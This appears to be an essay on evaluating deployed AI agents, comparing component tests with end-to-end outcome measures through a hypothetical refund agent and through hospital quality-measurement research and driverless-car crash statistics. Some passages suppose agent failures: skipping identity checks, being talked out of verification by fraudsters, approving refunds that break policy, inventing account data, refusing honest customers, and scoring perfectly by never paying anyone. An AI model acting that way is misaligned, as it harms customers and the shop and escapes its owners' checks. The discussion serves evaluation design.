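# Component-level and end-to-end evaluation of deployed AI agents

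## What is tested: the model, the system and the result

An AI agent is software in which a language model, a neural network that produces text, works towards a goal by taking actions such as reading a customer's message, looking up an order or paying out a refund. Companies use agents to write code, staff support lines and operate other programs, and they need to know whether an agent will do its job and whether it will do harm. Component-level evaluation tests one part of the agent, most often the model's behaviour. End-to-end evaluation measures the results the whole agent produces, in a test environment or with real users. Component tests are usually quick and cheap, and a failure shows which part is at fault. End-to-end tests measure something closer to what people care about, but they cost more to run and are harder to interpret. People who assess hospitals have debated a similar choice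 since the early twentieth century, between judging a hospital by what its clinicians do and judging it by what happens to its patients.

### The parts of an agent system

NIST (2026), the US standards agency, describes an AI agent system as at least one generative AI model together with "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. The model is the trained network alone. It receives text or other input and returns output, but it cannot send an email or move money by itself. The software around it is called the harness (or "scaffold" in some papers). The harness gives the model standing instructions, the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools. When the model's output contains a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the task ends. The harness also keeps any memory that lasts between sessions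 and holds the permissions that determine which tools the model may use and on whose data.

Most agents have safeguards too, such as filters or rules that block certain actions, and they connect to outside services such as a payment processor. The agent system is all of these parts deployed together. Users are not part of the system, but they supply much of its input. A trace is the step-by-step record of a run, including its inputs, outputs, tool calls and results.

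*From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (Gu, 2026) divides an agent into six components: the model, a memory store, a part that selects what the model reads, a part that routes work to tools and sub-agents, the control loop, and a layer that verifies and restricts actions. The division is a way of organising the subject, not a measured formula. It is useful because engineers can change or switch off each of the other five components while keeping the same model, and the result may behave like a different agent. Gu therefore calls a model's reported score on an agent test a "model-plus-harness score".

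### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop has a support agent that can look up orders, verify a customer's identity, issue refunds and pass a conversation to a human employee. It must verify identity before issuing a refund. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for $60 back. The model should ask for identifying details and send them to the verification tool, which compares them with the shop's records. If they match, the model calls the refund tool and the payment service moves the money.

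*FraudBench* (2026), a test of banking agents against fraudsters, calls the identity check the most important factor in that setting, because account takeovers and the misuse of stolen personal details both depend on it.

The shop's engineers can put the rule in a written policy or in the tools, and their choice affects how useful a test of the model is. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a test environment for banking agents, the rule is part of the written policy. The customer must correctly give two out of four details (date of birth, email, phone number, address), and a full name is not enough. If a shop relied on such a passage alone, enforcement would depend entirely on the model following it. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), which tests voice agents on a utility's billing line, builds the rule into the tools. Every account tool blocks access until verification succeeds, and three failures lock further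 attempts. A model that skips the check there gets no account data, but it could still invent some.

Engineers can also place a gate between the model and its tools, as in *LedgerAgent* (2026). In one of its traces, a customer returns a tablet and asks for the refund on a Mastercard. The customer had paid with a gift card, and the shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's profile. The model agrees anyway. The gate blocks the refund and returns the reason to the model.

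Suppose a model skips the identity check in one conversation out of fifty. That is a serious fault at a shop with only a written policy, but the same behaviour may be only an annoyance at a shop whose refund tool stays locked until verification succeeds.

### Levels of testing

The smallest test examines a single model response. Testers write a conversation in which the customer has demanded a refund and given only a name, then check whether the model's next output asks for more details or calls the refund tool. They can repeat this with a thousand different wordings to measure how often the model makes the right next move, given this kind of text. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends suites of small behavioural tests as a complement to larger end-to-end suites, and gives an example that runs in under five seconds.

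Other components can be tested without the model. A tester can call the refund tool directly from an unverified session and see whether it issues a refund, or give the verification tool a wrong address. These are ordinary software tests, and for the shop with the locked tool they give more direct evidence about wrongful refunds than questioning the model, however many questions the tester asks.

A full run takes place in a sandbox, a closed copy of the working environment with invented customers and no real payments. Another language model often plays the customer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* outlines such a test for a refund. The agent must call the identity check, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation, all within ten turns. At the end, the ticket must be marked as resolved and the refund as processed, and an LLM judge (a language model that grades another system's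 output) rates the empathy of the replies. Such a test can grade the final state, the steps or both, and the two grades may differ widely. In *CXBench* (2026), by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 80% of the customer-service runs that reached the correct final state failed the check on required steps.

Only real use can show how many refunds went to impostors or how many honest customers gave up at the identity check. This evidence is slow to arrive and partly hidden, because a refund to an impostor looks like any other refund in the shop's database, at least until the real customer complains.

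Results can differ between levels of testing. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven chatbot applications for tasks such as planning a trip or a meal. NIST tested them with preset prompts, with human attackers, and in a field test where people used them for ordinary tasks. NIST calls the preset-prompt tests "model testing", though the prompts went to the whole application. In the example scores that NIST (2025) published, where 10 is the highest risk, a travel planner scored 0.72 on preset prompts and 2.36 in the field test, while a meal planner scored 6.30 on preset prompts and 2.80 in the field test.

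Users' opinions, which are included in the field scores but could not be collected with the preset prompts, do not explain the gap. On expert annotators' labels alone, the travel planner still rises from 0.72 on the preset prompts to 3.06 in the field, and the meal planner still falls from 6.30 to 3.56. The field scores could not have been predicted from the preset prompts. However, the pilot's examples are too few to show which level deserves more trust, especially since the field testers worked from written instructions.

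### Structure, process and outcome

Medicine has older terms for these distinctions. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, first published in 1966, Donabedian (2005) sorts the evidence on care into structure, process and outcome. Structure is the setting and means of care, including facilities, equipment and staff qualifications. Process is what clinicians do, from taking a history to performing an operation. Outcome is the patient's recovery, function and survival. *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, a guide from the US healthcare research agency AHRQ, gives current examples: the proportion of board-certified physicians for structure, the percentage of people who receive mammograms for process, and the death rate after surgery for outcome. Most publicly reported measures are process measures.

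Avedis Donabedian, a physician, called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of care but listed reasons for caution. Outcomes depend on much besides care, some take decades to appear, and a bad one doesn't show where the mistake was made. Even an apparent success can be doubtful. For example, surgeons who fixed a dislocated hip in the approved position could cripple a Navajo patient who spent the day on the floor or on horseback. Donabedian thought judgments of process were less stable, but might be more relevant when the question was whether doctors were practising medicine properly.

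The quarrel dates back at least to the early 1900s, when Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon, began arguing that every hospital should follow each patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked and, if it had not, ask why. *The End Results of Health Care* (Donabedian, 1989) tells his story. Codman kept a card for each patient, with the symptoms, the diagnosis, the treatment plan, the complications and the result each year afterwards. In 1914 he resigned from Massachusetts General Hospital and applied to be its surgeon-in-chief, on the ground that his results over ten years had been better than those of its other surgeons. He used the cards to review the care itself, although the outcome camp claims him as a founder. For each failure he recorded a probable cause, such as poor diagnostic skill, missing equipment or a disease that no one could have cured.

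In 1974 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine said that "Quality should be measured by results". One member, Mildred Morehead, dissented, warning that emphasizing outcomes would hurt efforts to improve practice. *Measuring the Quality of Medical Care* (McAuliffe, 1979) reviews the arguments on both sides. Advocates of outcomes held that health is the point of care, that results settle disputes over whose methods work, and that intangibles such as a doctor's judgment are reflected in how patients fare. They objected that process audits required long checklists of often unproven procedures, and that a record shows that a doctor did something but not how well.

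McAuliffe replied that good care often fails and patients often recover despite bad care. Researchers run randomised trials because they cannot otherwise separate the effect of a treatment from everything else that affects patients. An auditor who infers a hospital's quality from its death rate makes the same causal inference without the trial. Differences in case mix, meaning how sick the patients are and what they need, can hide differences in the quality of care. Across 34 hospitals, the type of operation and the patients' physical condition accounted for 74.4% of the variance in surgical death rates.

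McAuliffe also thought that critics had undersold process. One of them, R. H. Brook, had called the correlations between process and outcome weak. In Brook's own figures for three diagnoses the correlation was only 0.30, yet 89.9% of patients with adequate care had satisfactory outcomes, against 55.1% of the rest. Without controls the gap does not prove that better care caused the better results, as McAuliffe granted, but it is hardly a sign that process is irrelevant. The review concluded that neither kind of measure was clearly superior. (Process measures also have a statistical advantage, since they can need far fewer cases to reveal a difference.)

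McAuliffe's case rests partly on defining "quality" as how well clinicians perform. Under that definition, watching them perform measures quality directly, and the patient's health is indirect evidence. This suits a regulator deciding whether to sanction a doctor, but it suits the refund agent's owner less well, since the owner may care little how the model performs as long as impostors are not paid. The objection about missing controls also has less force in a sandbox, where testers can run the same task from the same starting point with two different models, which Codman could not do with patients. It applies fully again once the agent deals with real customers.

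### The triad applied to agents

| | Hospital | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Staff qualifications, equipment, organisation | Model version, harness, tools, permissions, any lock on the refund tool |
| Process | History taken, tests ordered, treatment given | Details requested, tools called, and in what order |
| Outcome | Survival, recovery, complications | Rightful customers repaid, money lost to impostors, honest customers turned away |

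The match is inexact in several places. A test of a single model response belongs between the first two rows. Donabedian separated the care doctors provide from their capacity to provide it, and suggested that hypothetical test situations could gauge capacity. A scripted conversation with an invented customer is a hypothetical situation of this kind.

A larger gap is in the evidence for the standard. When an auditor checks that a patient with a certain pneumonia received penicillin, clinical research has already linked the drug to recovery. Developers who check that a model asks for two personal details seldom have a comparable study linking that behaviour to fewer wrongful refunds. The link may even be weak, since a thief who has tricked a customer out of an email address and a date of birth will pass the check, and the agent will get full marks for process. Medical evidence was uneven too,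 and McAuliffe wrote in 1979 that there was relatively little scientific evidence on whether medical procedures worked. But medicine had an established way of finding out, and most tests of models have no similar research to support them.

Anthropic uses "outcome" for the final state of the environment at the end of a run, for example whether a reservation exists in the database. Checking that state is better than relying on the agent's statement that it has booked the flight. In a sandbox, though, the reservation isn't for a real person. "Final state" is a safer term than "outcome" because a "processed" entry in a test database resembles what Donabedian called a procedural end point, an intermediate result on the way to something that matters to a person.

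Donabedian described care as a chain of events, each the end of the one before and a means to the next. Every link needs its own evidence, and an inference that skips links gets weaker the more it skips. He was more hopeful about combining several well-chosen measures, which might work like borings in a geological survey, where a few narrow samples are enough to reconstruct the whole if the ground between them is continuous. For the refund agent, the chain runs from the model's next output through the harness, a refund tool that may or may not be locked, and a customer who may or may not be honest, to a payment. When does knowledge of one part justify a conclusion about the whole?

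## How much data it takes to see a difference in quality

Evaluators sometimes have to rely on evidence about one component because evidence about the whole system would take too long to collect. Serious failures are rare in most settings where a company would trust an agent with money, and many of them have causes other than the agent. A drop in the agent's quality can therefore go undetected in outcome figures for years, even though it shows in the agent's behaviour within days. This difference in detection time is probably the best argument for testing components, and health researchers have quantified it.

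### Two identical hospitals

In the early 1990s the Scottish Office published death rates for Scottish hospital patients. Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, asked whether such figures could reveal a real difference in treatment. They imagined two hospitals, A and B, each admitting 450 heart-attack patients a year. The hospitals serve populations with the same age, class and ethnic mix, family doctors refer the same types of patient to both, and staff diagnose heart attacks in the same way. These assumptions rule out differences in case mix, which no real comparison can fully do. The hospitals differ only in how often they use four treatments of proven benefit: aspirin, clot-dissolving drugs, beta blockers and ACE inhibitors.

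From the trial results, Mant and Hicks estimated that 30% of patients would die in a hospital that used none of these treatments, and 14% in one that used them fully. They assumed that hospital A used none and let hospital B's death rate vary. For each death rate, they calculated how much treatment B must be giving, and then how many patients an observer would need to detect a significant difference in deaths or in treatment. They set the power, the chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists, at 80%, and the significance level, the chance of a false alarm if there is no difference, at 5%.

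| B's death rate (A's is 30%) | B's use of proven treatments (A's is 0%) | Data needed if comparing deaths | Data needed if comparing treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 56% | 1 year | Under 2 weeks (12 patients per hospital) |
| 25% | 31% | 3 years | About 3 weeks (27 patients per hospital) |
| 29% | 6% | 73 years | 4 months |

The difference between 30% and 25% amounts to 22 lives a year, and detecting it takes three years of death records. The one-point difference in the last row is too small to detect by counting deaths. Mant and Hicks thought it probably still mattered, because saving one life per 100 patients is a larger benefit than a large trial had found for early beta blockers.

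Most of their assumptions make differences in death rates easier to detect. They started from the highest mortality in the Scottish figures and assumed that the benefits of the four treatments add up. If untreated patients died at 11%, as in some of the trials, full treatment would lower mortality by about 5 percentage points rather than 16, and the difference in deaths would be even harder to detect.

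However, the example assumes that hospital A never gives the treatment, which makes the difference in treatment easier to detect. If A already treated 47% of its patients and B 53%, the one-point gap in mortality would be the same, but an auditor would need about 1,000 patients per hospital to see the difference in treatment. That would take more than two years of admissions instead of four months. Comparing deaths would still take about 60 years, so comparing treatment would still be faster, but by a smaller margin.

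Mant and Hicks were more worried about what an audit of four treatments leaves out. The skill of the cardiac arrest team and the way staff handle complications also affect survival. If such factors matter a great deal, death rates become more useful, because they reflect all of them. *Assessing the quality of care*, an editorial on the study, adds the usual condition that research must support the process being measured.

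### The same calculation for the refund agent

The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of cases needed in each group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. For a two-sided 5% significance level z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power z₂ is 0.84, so the first factor comes to about 7.85. With death rates of 30% and 29% the formula gives about 32,600 patients per hospital, which at 450 a year is the 73 years in the table. (It runs low for samples as small as 27 and needs a correction there.)

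The difference between the rates enters as a square. Halve it and the number of cases roughly quadruples.

Suppose the online shop wants to compare its current refund agent with a new version. The current version pays an impostor in 1 task out of 10,000, and the new one in 2 out of 10,000. The bracket is about 0.0003 and the squared difference is 0.00000001, so the shop needs about 235,000 tasks per version. If the current version also skips the identity check in 1% of tasks and the new one in 2%, the bracket for that comparison is 0.0295 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so about 2,300 tasks per version are enough. With 1,000 refund requests a day, split evenly between the versions, the shop would need about 470 days to compare how often they pay impostors and less than five to compare how often they skip the identity check.

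The example assumes that a fixed 1% of skipped checks lead to a wrongful refund, so the rates of skipped checks and wrongful refunds reflect the same deterioration. When both rates are small, the sample needed to compare outcomes is the sample needed to compare the process divided by that percentage. If only one skipped check in a thousand let an impostor through, the outcome comparison would need more than two million tasks per version, while the process comparison would still need 2,300.

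Wrongful refunds with other causes make the difference harder to detect. If thieves who pass the check with stolen details cause another 5 wrongful refunds per 10,000 tasks under either version, the shop is comparing rates of 6 and 7 per 10,000 instead of 1 and 2. The difference is the same size, but the shop now needs about a million tasks per version to detect it.

So far this favours the component test heavily, but the comparison assumes that a fixed 1% of skipped checks lead to a wrongful refund. Suppose a third version skips the check in only 0.5% of tasks, half as often as the current one, but mostly when a fraudster has persuaded the model not to ask. If one in ten skips now leads to a wrongful refund, the shop loses money in 5 tasks per 10,000, five times as often as with the current version. The component test would still show an improvement, quickly and with high statistical confidence.

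The formula also assumes that every task is independent. A tester who runs 50 scripted conversations 46 times each has 2,300 runs but only 50 situations, and the results may be a poor guide to how the agent handles other situations. Testers can collect wrongful refunds much faster by filling the sandbox with impostors, but the rate they measure then depends on how many impostors they invented and how clever they made them.

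### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A shop may have no wrongful refunds to compare. If the true rate of wrongful refunds is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is very nearly 3/n. This is the basis of the rule of three: after n cases without an event, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n.

A run of 2,300 tasks without a wrongful refund therefore rules out only rates above about 13 per 10,000. It can't rule out the new version's rate of 2 per 10,000, or even a rate six times higher. To show that wrongful refunds occur in fewer than 1 task in 10,000, the shop needs 30,000 tasks without one, and it needs to be sure that no impostor went undetected.

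The same arithmetic applies to behaviour. A model that never skips the check in 300 test conversations may still skip it in one conversation in a hundred. Here, though, testers can run another 3,000 conversations over the weekend.

### Why adjusting for case mix falls short

Mant and Hicks assumed that hospitals did not differ in case mix. People who compare real hospitals usually try to remove such differences by risk adjustment. They estimate from past records how age, diagnosis and other factors affect the risk of death, calculate the expected number of deaths among a hospital's patients, and divide the actual number by the expected one to get a standardised mortality ratio.

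Lilford, Brown and Nicholl (2007), in *Use of process measures to monitor the quality of clinical practice*, regard faith in outcomes as a measure of quality as a fallacy. Their basic objection is that outcomes have a low signal-to-noise ratio, where the signal is quality of care and the noise is everything else that affects patients. They cite a systematic review that found only a low correlation between the quality of clinical practice and hospital mortality, though this finding could also count against process measures. They also cite modelling in which more than half of the hospitals with the worst care are likely to have death rates in the normal range.

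They argue that risk adjustment cannot fix this, partly because it covers only what someone has measured. Hospitals record illnesses differently. A hospital near a hospice can discharge dying patients there, so their deaths may not appear in the hospital's figures.

The other, less obvious problem is that adjustment can increase the bias it is supposed to remove. This happens when a risk factor is more dangerous in some places than in others. Lilford and Pronovost (2010), in *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*, give the example of diabetes in Glasgow and in Four Oaks, an English suburb. Suppose 10% of diabetic inpatients die on average across the country, but 14% die in Glasgow because the disease is more severe there. For 1,000 such patients, the model expects 100 deaths but Glasgow has 140, so its hospital appears 40% worse than expected even though its doctors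 have done nothing wrong.

Lilford and Pronovost also estimate how much of the mortality figure is noise. A large Harvard study had found avoidable deaths in 0.25% of admissions. If about 5% of inpatients die, only one death in twenty is preventable. Suppose one hospital has twice as many preventable deaths as another and the same number of other deaths. By the formula above, an observer counting all deaths would need about 122,000 admissions per hospital to detect the difference. An observer who could identify the preventable deaths without error would need about 9,400, because preventable deaths are rare. The additional admissions are needed when preventable deaths are counted together with deaths that no one could have prevented.

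A company that sells the same refund agent to two shops can adjust its results for order value and the age of customer accounts, but not for an unnoticed fraud ring targeting one of the shops.

### What process measures offer, and what outcomes are still for

Lilford and colleagues were writing mainly about "data for judgment", meaning figures that funders use to reward or punish. They saw four advantages in process measures for this purpose. One is that an auditor can divide errors by the number of opportunities for error instead of by the number of patients. This removes some of the case-mix bias, because sicker patients need more done for them and so there are more chances for a mistake. For the shop, this means dividing the number of skipped checks by the number of requests that required a check. Otherwise an agent that handles mostly refunds will look worse than one that answers questions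 about delivery dates.

Process results also carry less stigma, because staff learn that they need to improve a particular thing, not that their hospital is bad. They prompt action at every hospital with room to improve. In a simple model, shifting the whole distribution of quality by 10% produces a 10% gain in health, while improving only the bottom tenth of hospitals produces a 7.2% gain, even if the regulator identifies that tenth perfectly. Process measures are also useful when harm comes long after the mistake, as when a doctor fails to monitor a diabetic patient for protein in the urine.

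Most of this applies to agents too, except the point about stigma. One of the main drawbacks of measuring process in medicine is also smaller for agents. Lilford and colleagues conceded that it was expensive, because someone with clinical training had to read the case notes. An agent's harness can save a trace of every run, and software can search the traces for a missing identity check at almost no cost.

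Their other warnings still apply. The monitored process has to be valid and important, and people may neglect whatever the auditors aren't watching. A developer who tunes a model until it never skips the identity check may not notice that it has started refusing refunds to honest customers.

Lilford and colleagues still saw uses for outcome data. Researchers can use it to generate hypotheses, since even a weak association between staffing and mortality may justify a closer look. Managers can watch it for abrupt changes or for results more than three standard deviations from the norm. An outbreak of infection may lead investigators to the hospital's water supply, which an audit of the doctors would not have covered. The public is also entitled to see outcome data, with a proper warning.

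For a refund agent, the second of these uses is perhaps the most valuable. If complaints about stolen refunds triple in the week after an update, the shop should investigate, even if none of its tests has failed. Lilford and Pronovost later added a caution from Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust whose high death rate set off a series of inquiries. They argued that an investigation is itself a sanction, and that inquirers who expect to find faults will generally find some. Other hospitals might have looked as bad under the same scrutiny, they said, though they didn't claim that Mid Staffordshire was blameless. A false alarm does much less harm to a software team that inspects its traces after a bad week than to a hospital under inquiry.

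Some outcomes do track quality well enough to judge it by. Lilford and Pronovost name deaths after technically demanding procedures such as heart surgery, and rates of hospital-acquired bloodstream infection. But they expected surgical deaths to become a weaker measure of quality as poor practice disappeared, because chance would then account for more of the remaining differences. Likewise, as two versions of an agent improve, it should take longer to tell from their outcomes which is safer.

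Jonathan Mant took a more balanced position when he returned to the subject in *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001). He still held that process measures were more sensitive to differences in quality, but he granted the older arguments for outcomes. He thought better data collection and case-mix adjustment were worth the effort if variation in care was likely to cause significant variation in outcomes and the outcome was common enough for real differences to show up in the figures.

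These conditions seem more useful than a general preference for either side. They can also apply differently to different outcomes of the same agent. For example, honest customers who give up at the identity check may be 3% of all customers, and the shop can count them within days, but refunds to impostors may not meet Mant's second condition for years.

### Chance and case mix in process measures

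Process measures are not immune to the same troubles. Abel, Saunders and colleagues (2017), in *Variation and statistical reliability of publicly reported primary care diagnostic activity indicators*, analysed 16 measures of cancer diagnosis at nearly 8,000 English general practices. The process measures included the share of patients screened and the rate of urgent referrals. The outcome measures concerned patients who turned out to have cancer, for instance the share whose diagnosis followed an emergency hospital admission. (These are still some way from survival, which is the outcome patients would name.)

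Chance explained between 7% and 45% of the variance among practices on the process measures, and between 65% and 85% on the outcome measures. Abel and colleagues also calculated the reliability of each measure, meaning how well it can distinguish one practice from another:

reliability = variance between practices / (variance between practices + variance within a practice / n)

Here n is the number of observations at a practice. A value of 0 means all the differences are due to chance, and a value of 1 means they are all real. A common rule is to require at least 0.7, or 0.9 where money depends on the result. The three screening measures had median values of 0.96 or 0.97. The share of cancers found through emergencies had a median of 0.24, and it would take about 25 years of data for nine practices in ten to reach 0.7.

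Reliability seems to depend more on the number of events than on whether a measure is labelled process or outcome. A typical practice had six emergency diagnoses a year and only five urgent referrals for suspected lung cancer. The lung cancer referrals were the only process measure that wasn't reliable enough, with a reliability of 0.60. By the same logic, a test of how an agent behaves in a very unusual situation can be as noisy as a count of disasters if the testers have written only five examples.

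The results on case mix are a problem for those who favor process measures. Once Abel and colleagues had removed chance, patients' age and sex explained 20% to 75% of the remaining variance in process measures, against 5% to 31% in outcome measures. The highest figure was for bowel screening, so a practice may score low on that measure year after year, with near-perfect reliability, partly because of who lives nearby. Tinmouth's editorial on the study, *Unpacking quality indicators*, says that chance and case mix affect process measures, though less than outcome measures. That is right for chance and for the two combined, but the figures for age and sex alone suggest the opposite.

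A large sample reduces random error but not this kind of bias. If one shop's customers argue more about the identity check, its agent may skip the check more often than the same agent does elsewhere, and 100,000 traces will only make the misleading comparison more precise.

### Counting crashes

Driverless cars show how much data it takes to compare rates of rare outcomes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. In 2013, Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its fatality rate was no higher than this. Showing that its rate was 20% lower, with 80% power, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for a hundred cars driving day and night at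 25 miles per hour. The same test for injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, would take 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars' safety by test-driving alone before putting them on sale.

Driverless cars have now driven enough miles to show a difference in safety, at least for injuries. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer crashes involving an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 180, compared with more than 1,000 expected). They had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or a death (3, compared with 58 expected).

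The miles came from carrying passengers, not from tests before launch. The large effect also helped, since an 82% reduction is far easier to detect than the 20% in RAND's example. Both of Mant's conditions hold: the quality of driving strongly influences crashes, and injuries are common enough to count.

Case mix can still bias Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers. Waymo compares them in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and weights the human figures towards the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. It has not adjusted for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and it acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists. Lilford's objection to risk adjustment applies here in principle, but the remaining bias could explain the whole result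 only if it made human drivers look more than five times as dangerous as they are, which is hard to believe.

There is also outside support from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. The researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports and judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. The overall rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than for humans, but in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, it was 4% higher. The institute couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

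The 82% is an average over every version of the software that Waymo has used. As the company points out, splitting the miles by version would leave too few for firm conclusions. It approves each new release by other means, including simulation. Even this much outcome data therefore cannot show whether next month's release is safe. An owner who replaces a refund agent's model twice a year has the same problem with far fewer cases, and must either restart the count with each model or assume that the new model resembles the old one.

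There is still too little data to compare death rates. At the national rate in RAND's report, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles required. For this reason, Waymo doesn't report deaths as a separate category. It cites instead simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

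An agent's worst failures may be rarer still. To show that a refund agent exposes the shop's whole customer database less than once in a million tasks, the owner would need three million tasks without a leak. Even that would give little assurance against an attacker who later finds a working method and uses it repeatedly. A more frequent event can sometimes be counted as a proxy for the rare harm. In car crashes, injuries are a fairly reasonable proxy for deaths, because many of the collisions that injure people would have killed them at a higher speed. But how often an agent skips identity checks may not be connected in this way to its risk of leaking the database.

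## How an intermediate measure can mislead

A fast process measure is of little use if the process is only weakly linked to the result. Researchers can test this link on a large scale in US hospitals, which have reported since the early 2000s how often they give recommended treatments. The records of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, show which of their patients died.

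### Treatment scores and death rates

*Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction* (Bradley, Herrin and colleagues, 2006) compared process measures of heart attack care at 962 hospitals with risk-adjusted 30-day death rates among patients aged 66 or older. The process measures included giving aspirin and beta blockers on arrival and at discharge, prescribing ACE inhibitors, advising smokers to quit, and reopening the blocked artery quickly. Better performance on some measures was associated with lower mortality, but together the measures explained only 6.0% of the variation in mortality between hospitals, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24. The measures were also not close substitutes for one another. Hospitals that reliably gave one drug tended to give the others, but this was less strongly related to how quickly they reopened arteries.

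In *Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates*, Werner and Bradlow (2006) studied heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia at 3,657 hospitals. They compared hospitals at the 25th percentile on the treatment measures with hospitals at the 75th. For heart attacks, hospitals at the 75th percentile had 30-day mortality 0.6 percentage points lower and one-year mortality 1.2 points lower. For heart failure, the differences were 0.2 points or less. They concluded that the measures predicted only small differences in mortality.

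Ashish Jha and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion from much the same data. Lorber (2007) summarises their study of 3,720 hospitals in *The Inverse Relationship Between Mortality Rates and Performance*. Heart-attack mortality was 10.8% in the bottom quarter of hospitals by treatment score and 10.0% in the top quarter. For pneumonia the figures were 7.9% and 7.1%, and for heart failure 5.0% and 4.6%. If the bottom quarter had matched the top, about 2,200 fewer patients would have died.

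The numbers in the two studies are nearly the same. A difference of 0.8 percentage points, or one death in 125 patients, is small for a patient choosing a hospital, but it adds up to many deaths across a country.

The estimate of 2,200 lives assumes that a hospital that raised its score would also get the lower death rate. Werner, Bradlow and Asch (2008) cast doubt on this in *Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care*. They used the clinical trials behind each measure to calculate how much mortality should differ if the measured treatments were the only cause. For most of the heart-attack measures, the actual difference was three times as large. Hospitals that reliably give aspirin apparently do other things well too, and the score partly reflects them. A hospital that improved only the measured treatments might gain about a third of the apparent benefit, and rewarding the score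 could further weaken its link to mortality.

The same may be true of agents. A developer whose model never skips an identity check may also have tested the tools and watched the logs carefully. Another developer could train a model to make the check every time without doing any of that.

### Why a proven treatment may not separate good hospitals from bad

A treatment like aspirin can save many lives and still explain little of the difference between hospitals, because most hospitals already give it. Among 283 US hospitals between 2005 and 2009, the middle half scored between 87% and 97% on recommended heart-attack care.

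Suppose a treatment lowers a patient's risk of death by 5 percentage points, and the share of patients who receive it has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5 percentage points across hospitals. Differences in use then produce a standard deviation in death rates of 5% of 5 points, or 0.25 points. If hospital death rates have a total standard deviation of 1 point, the treatment explains 0.25² / 1², or about 6%, of the variance. If use varied twice as much, the same treatment would explain 25%.

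A low figure like Bradley's is therefore a poor guide to how much a treatment matters. If a shop compares five models that all make the identity check in at least 99% of tasks, the check rate will probably be of little use in predicting which model loses the most money. But if the shop concluded that the check was useless and removed it, it could lose a lot of money.

The measures also omit much of what hospitals do, as Mant and Hicks feared. The care they do cover may matter less at the top of the scale, where most hospitals are. In *Association of National Hospital Quality Measure adherence with long-term mortality and readmissions*, Shahian, Meyer and colleagues followed individual patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. Among heart-attack patients, survival over the next year was almost the same for those who received all the recommended care and those who received 50% to 99% of it,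 but clearly worse for those who received less than half. The results for heart failure were inconsistent.

Patient selection can even reverse the result. *Hospital‐level compliance with the commission on cancer's quality of care measures* (Nussbaum, Rushing and colleagues, 2021) examined about 769,000 cancer cases at 1,323 US hospitals. On six of the eight quality measures, patients whose care met the standard lived longer than those whose care did not. But hospitals that met the standard more often had better survival on only two measures, both of which require surgeons to remove enough lymph nodes for examination. On a lung cancer measure, patients at the highest-scoring hospitals had a 14% higher risk of death.

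That measure requires that surgery not be the first treatment for lung cancer that has reached certain lymph nodes. Surgeons who operated first had probably chosen fitter patients. The measure also counted the 16.4% of eligible patients who received no treatment as successes, because they had not had surgery first. Similarly, a refund agent scored on whether it avoids paying people without an identity check can get a perfect score by never paying anyone.

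In *Measuring Hospital Performance*, Shih and Schoenbaum (2007) defended the process measures against critics who wanted to discard them. They pointed out that death rates did not separate hospitals well either. When Medicare first published mortality for heart attacks and heart failure, it classed more than 98% of hospitals as no different from the national rate. They also argued that short-term mortality is too narrow a test. Advice on smoking doesn't lower a heart-failure patient's risk of dying in the next few weeks, but even three minutes of it helps some patients quit. Both points seem right, although the second is a reason to choose a better outcome measure rather than to stop measuring outcomes.

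### Faster treatment and unchanged mortality

An intermediate measure can improve over time without a clear improvement in the outcome. In the most serious type of heart attack, doctors reopen a blocked artery, usually by inflating a small balloon inside it. Door-to-balloon time is the time from the patient's arrival at the hospital until the artery is reopened, and US guidelines recommend 90 minutes or less. The American College of Cardiology's *NCDR Study Shows D2B Times for STEMI Have Improved* (2013) reports a study by Daniel Menees and colleagues of 96,738 of these patients at 515 hospitals. Between 2005–06 and 2008–09, the median time fell from 83 minutes to 67, and the share of patients treated within 90 minutes rose from 59.7% to 83.1%. Risk-adjusted mortality in hospital went from 5.0% to 4.7%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

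Menees and colleagues suggested that hospitals had shortened a part of the delay that no longer mattered most. Heart muscle starts to die when the artery closes, which may be hours before the patient reaches the hospital. The college's president replied that quality of life matters as well as survival, and that faster treatment protects it by preserving heart muscle.

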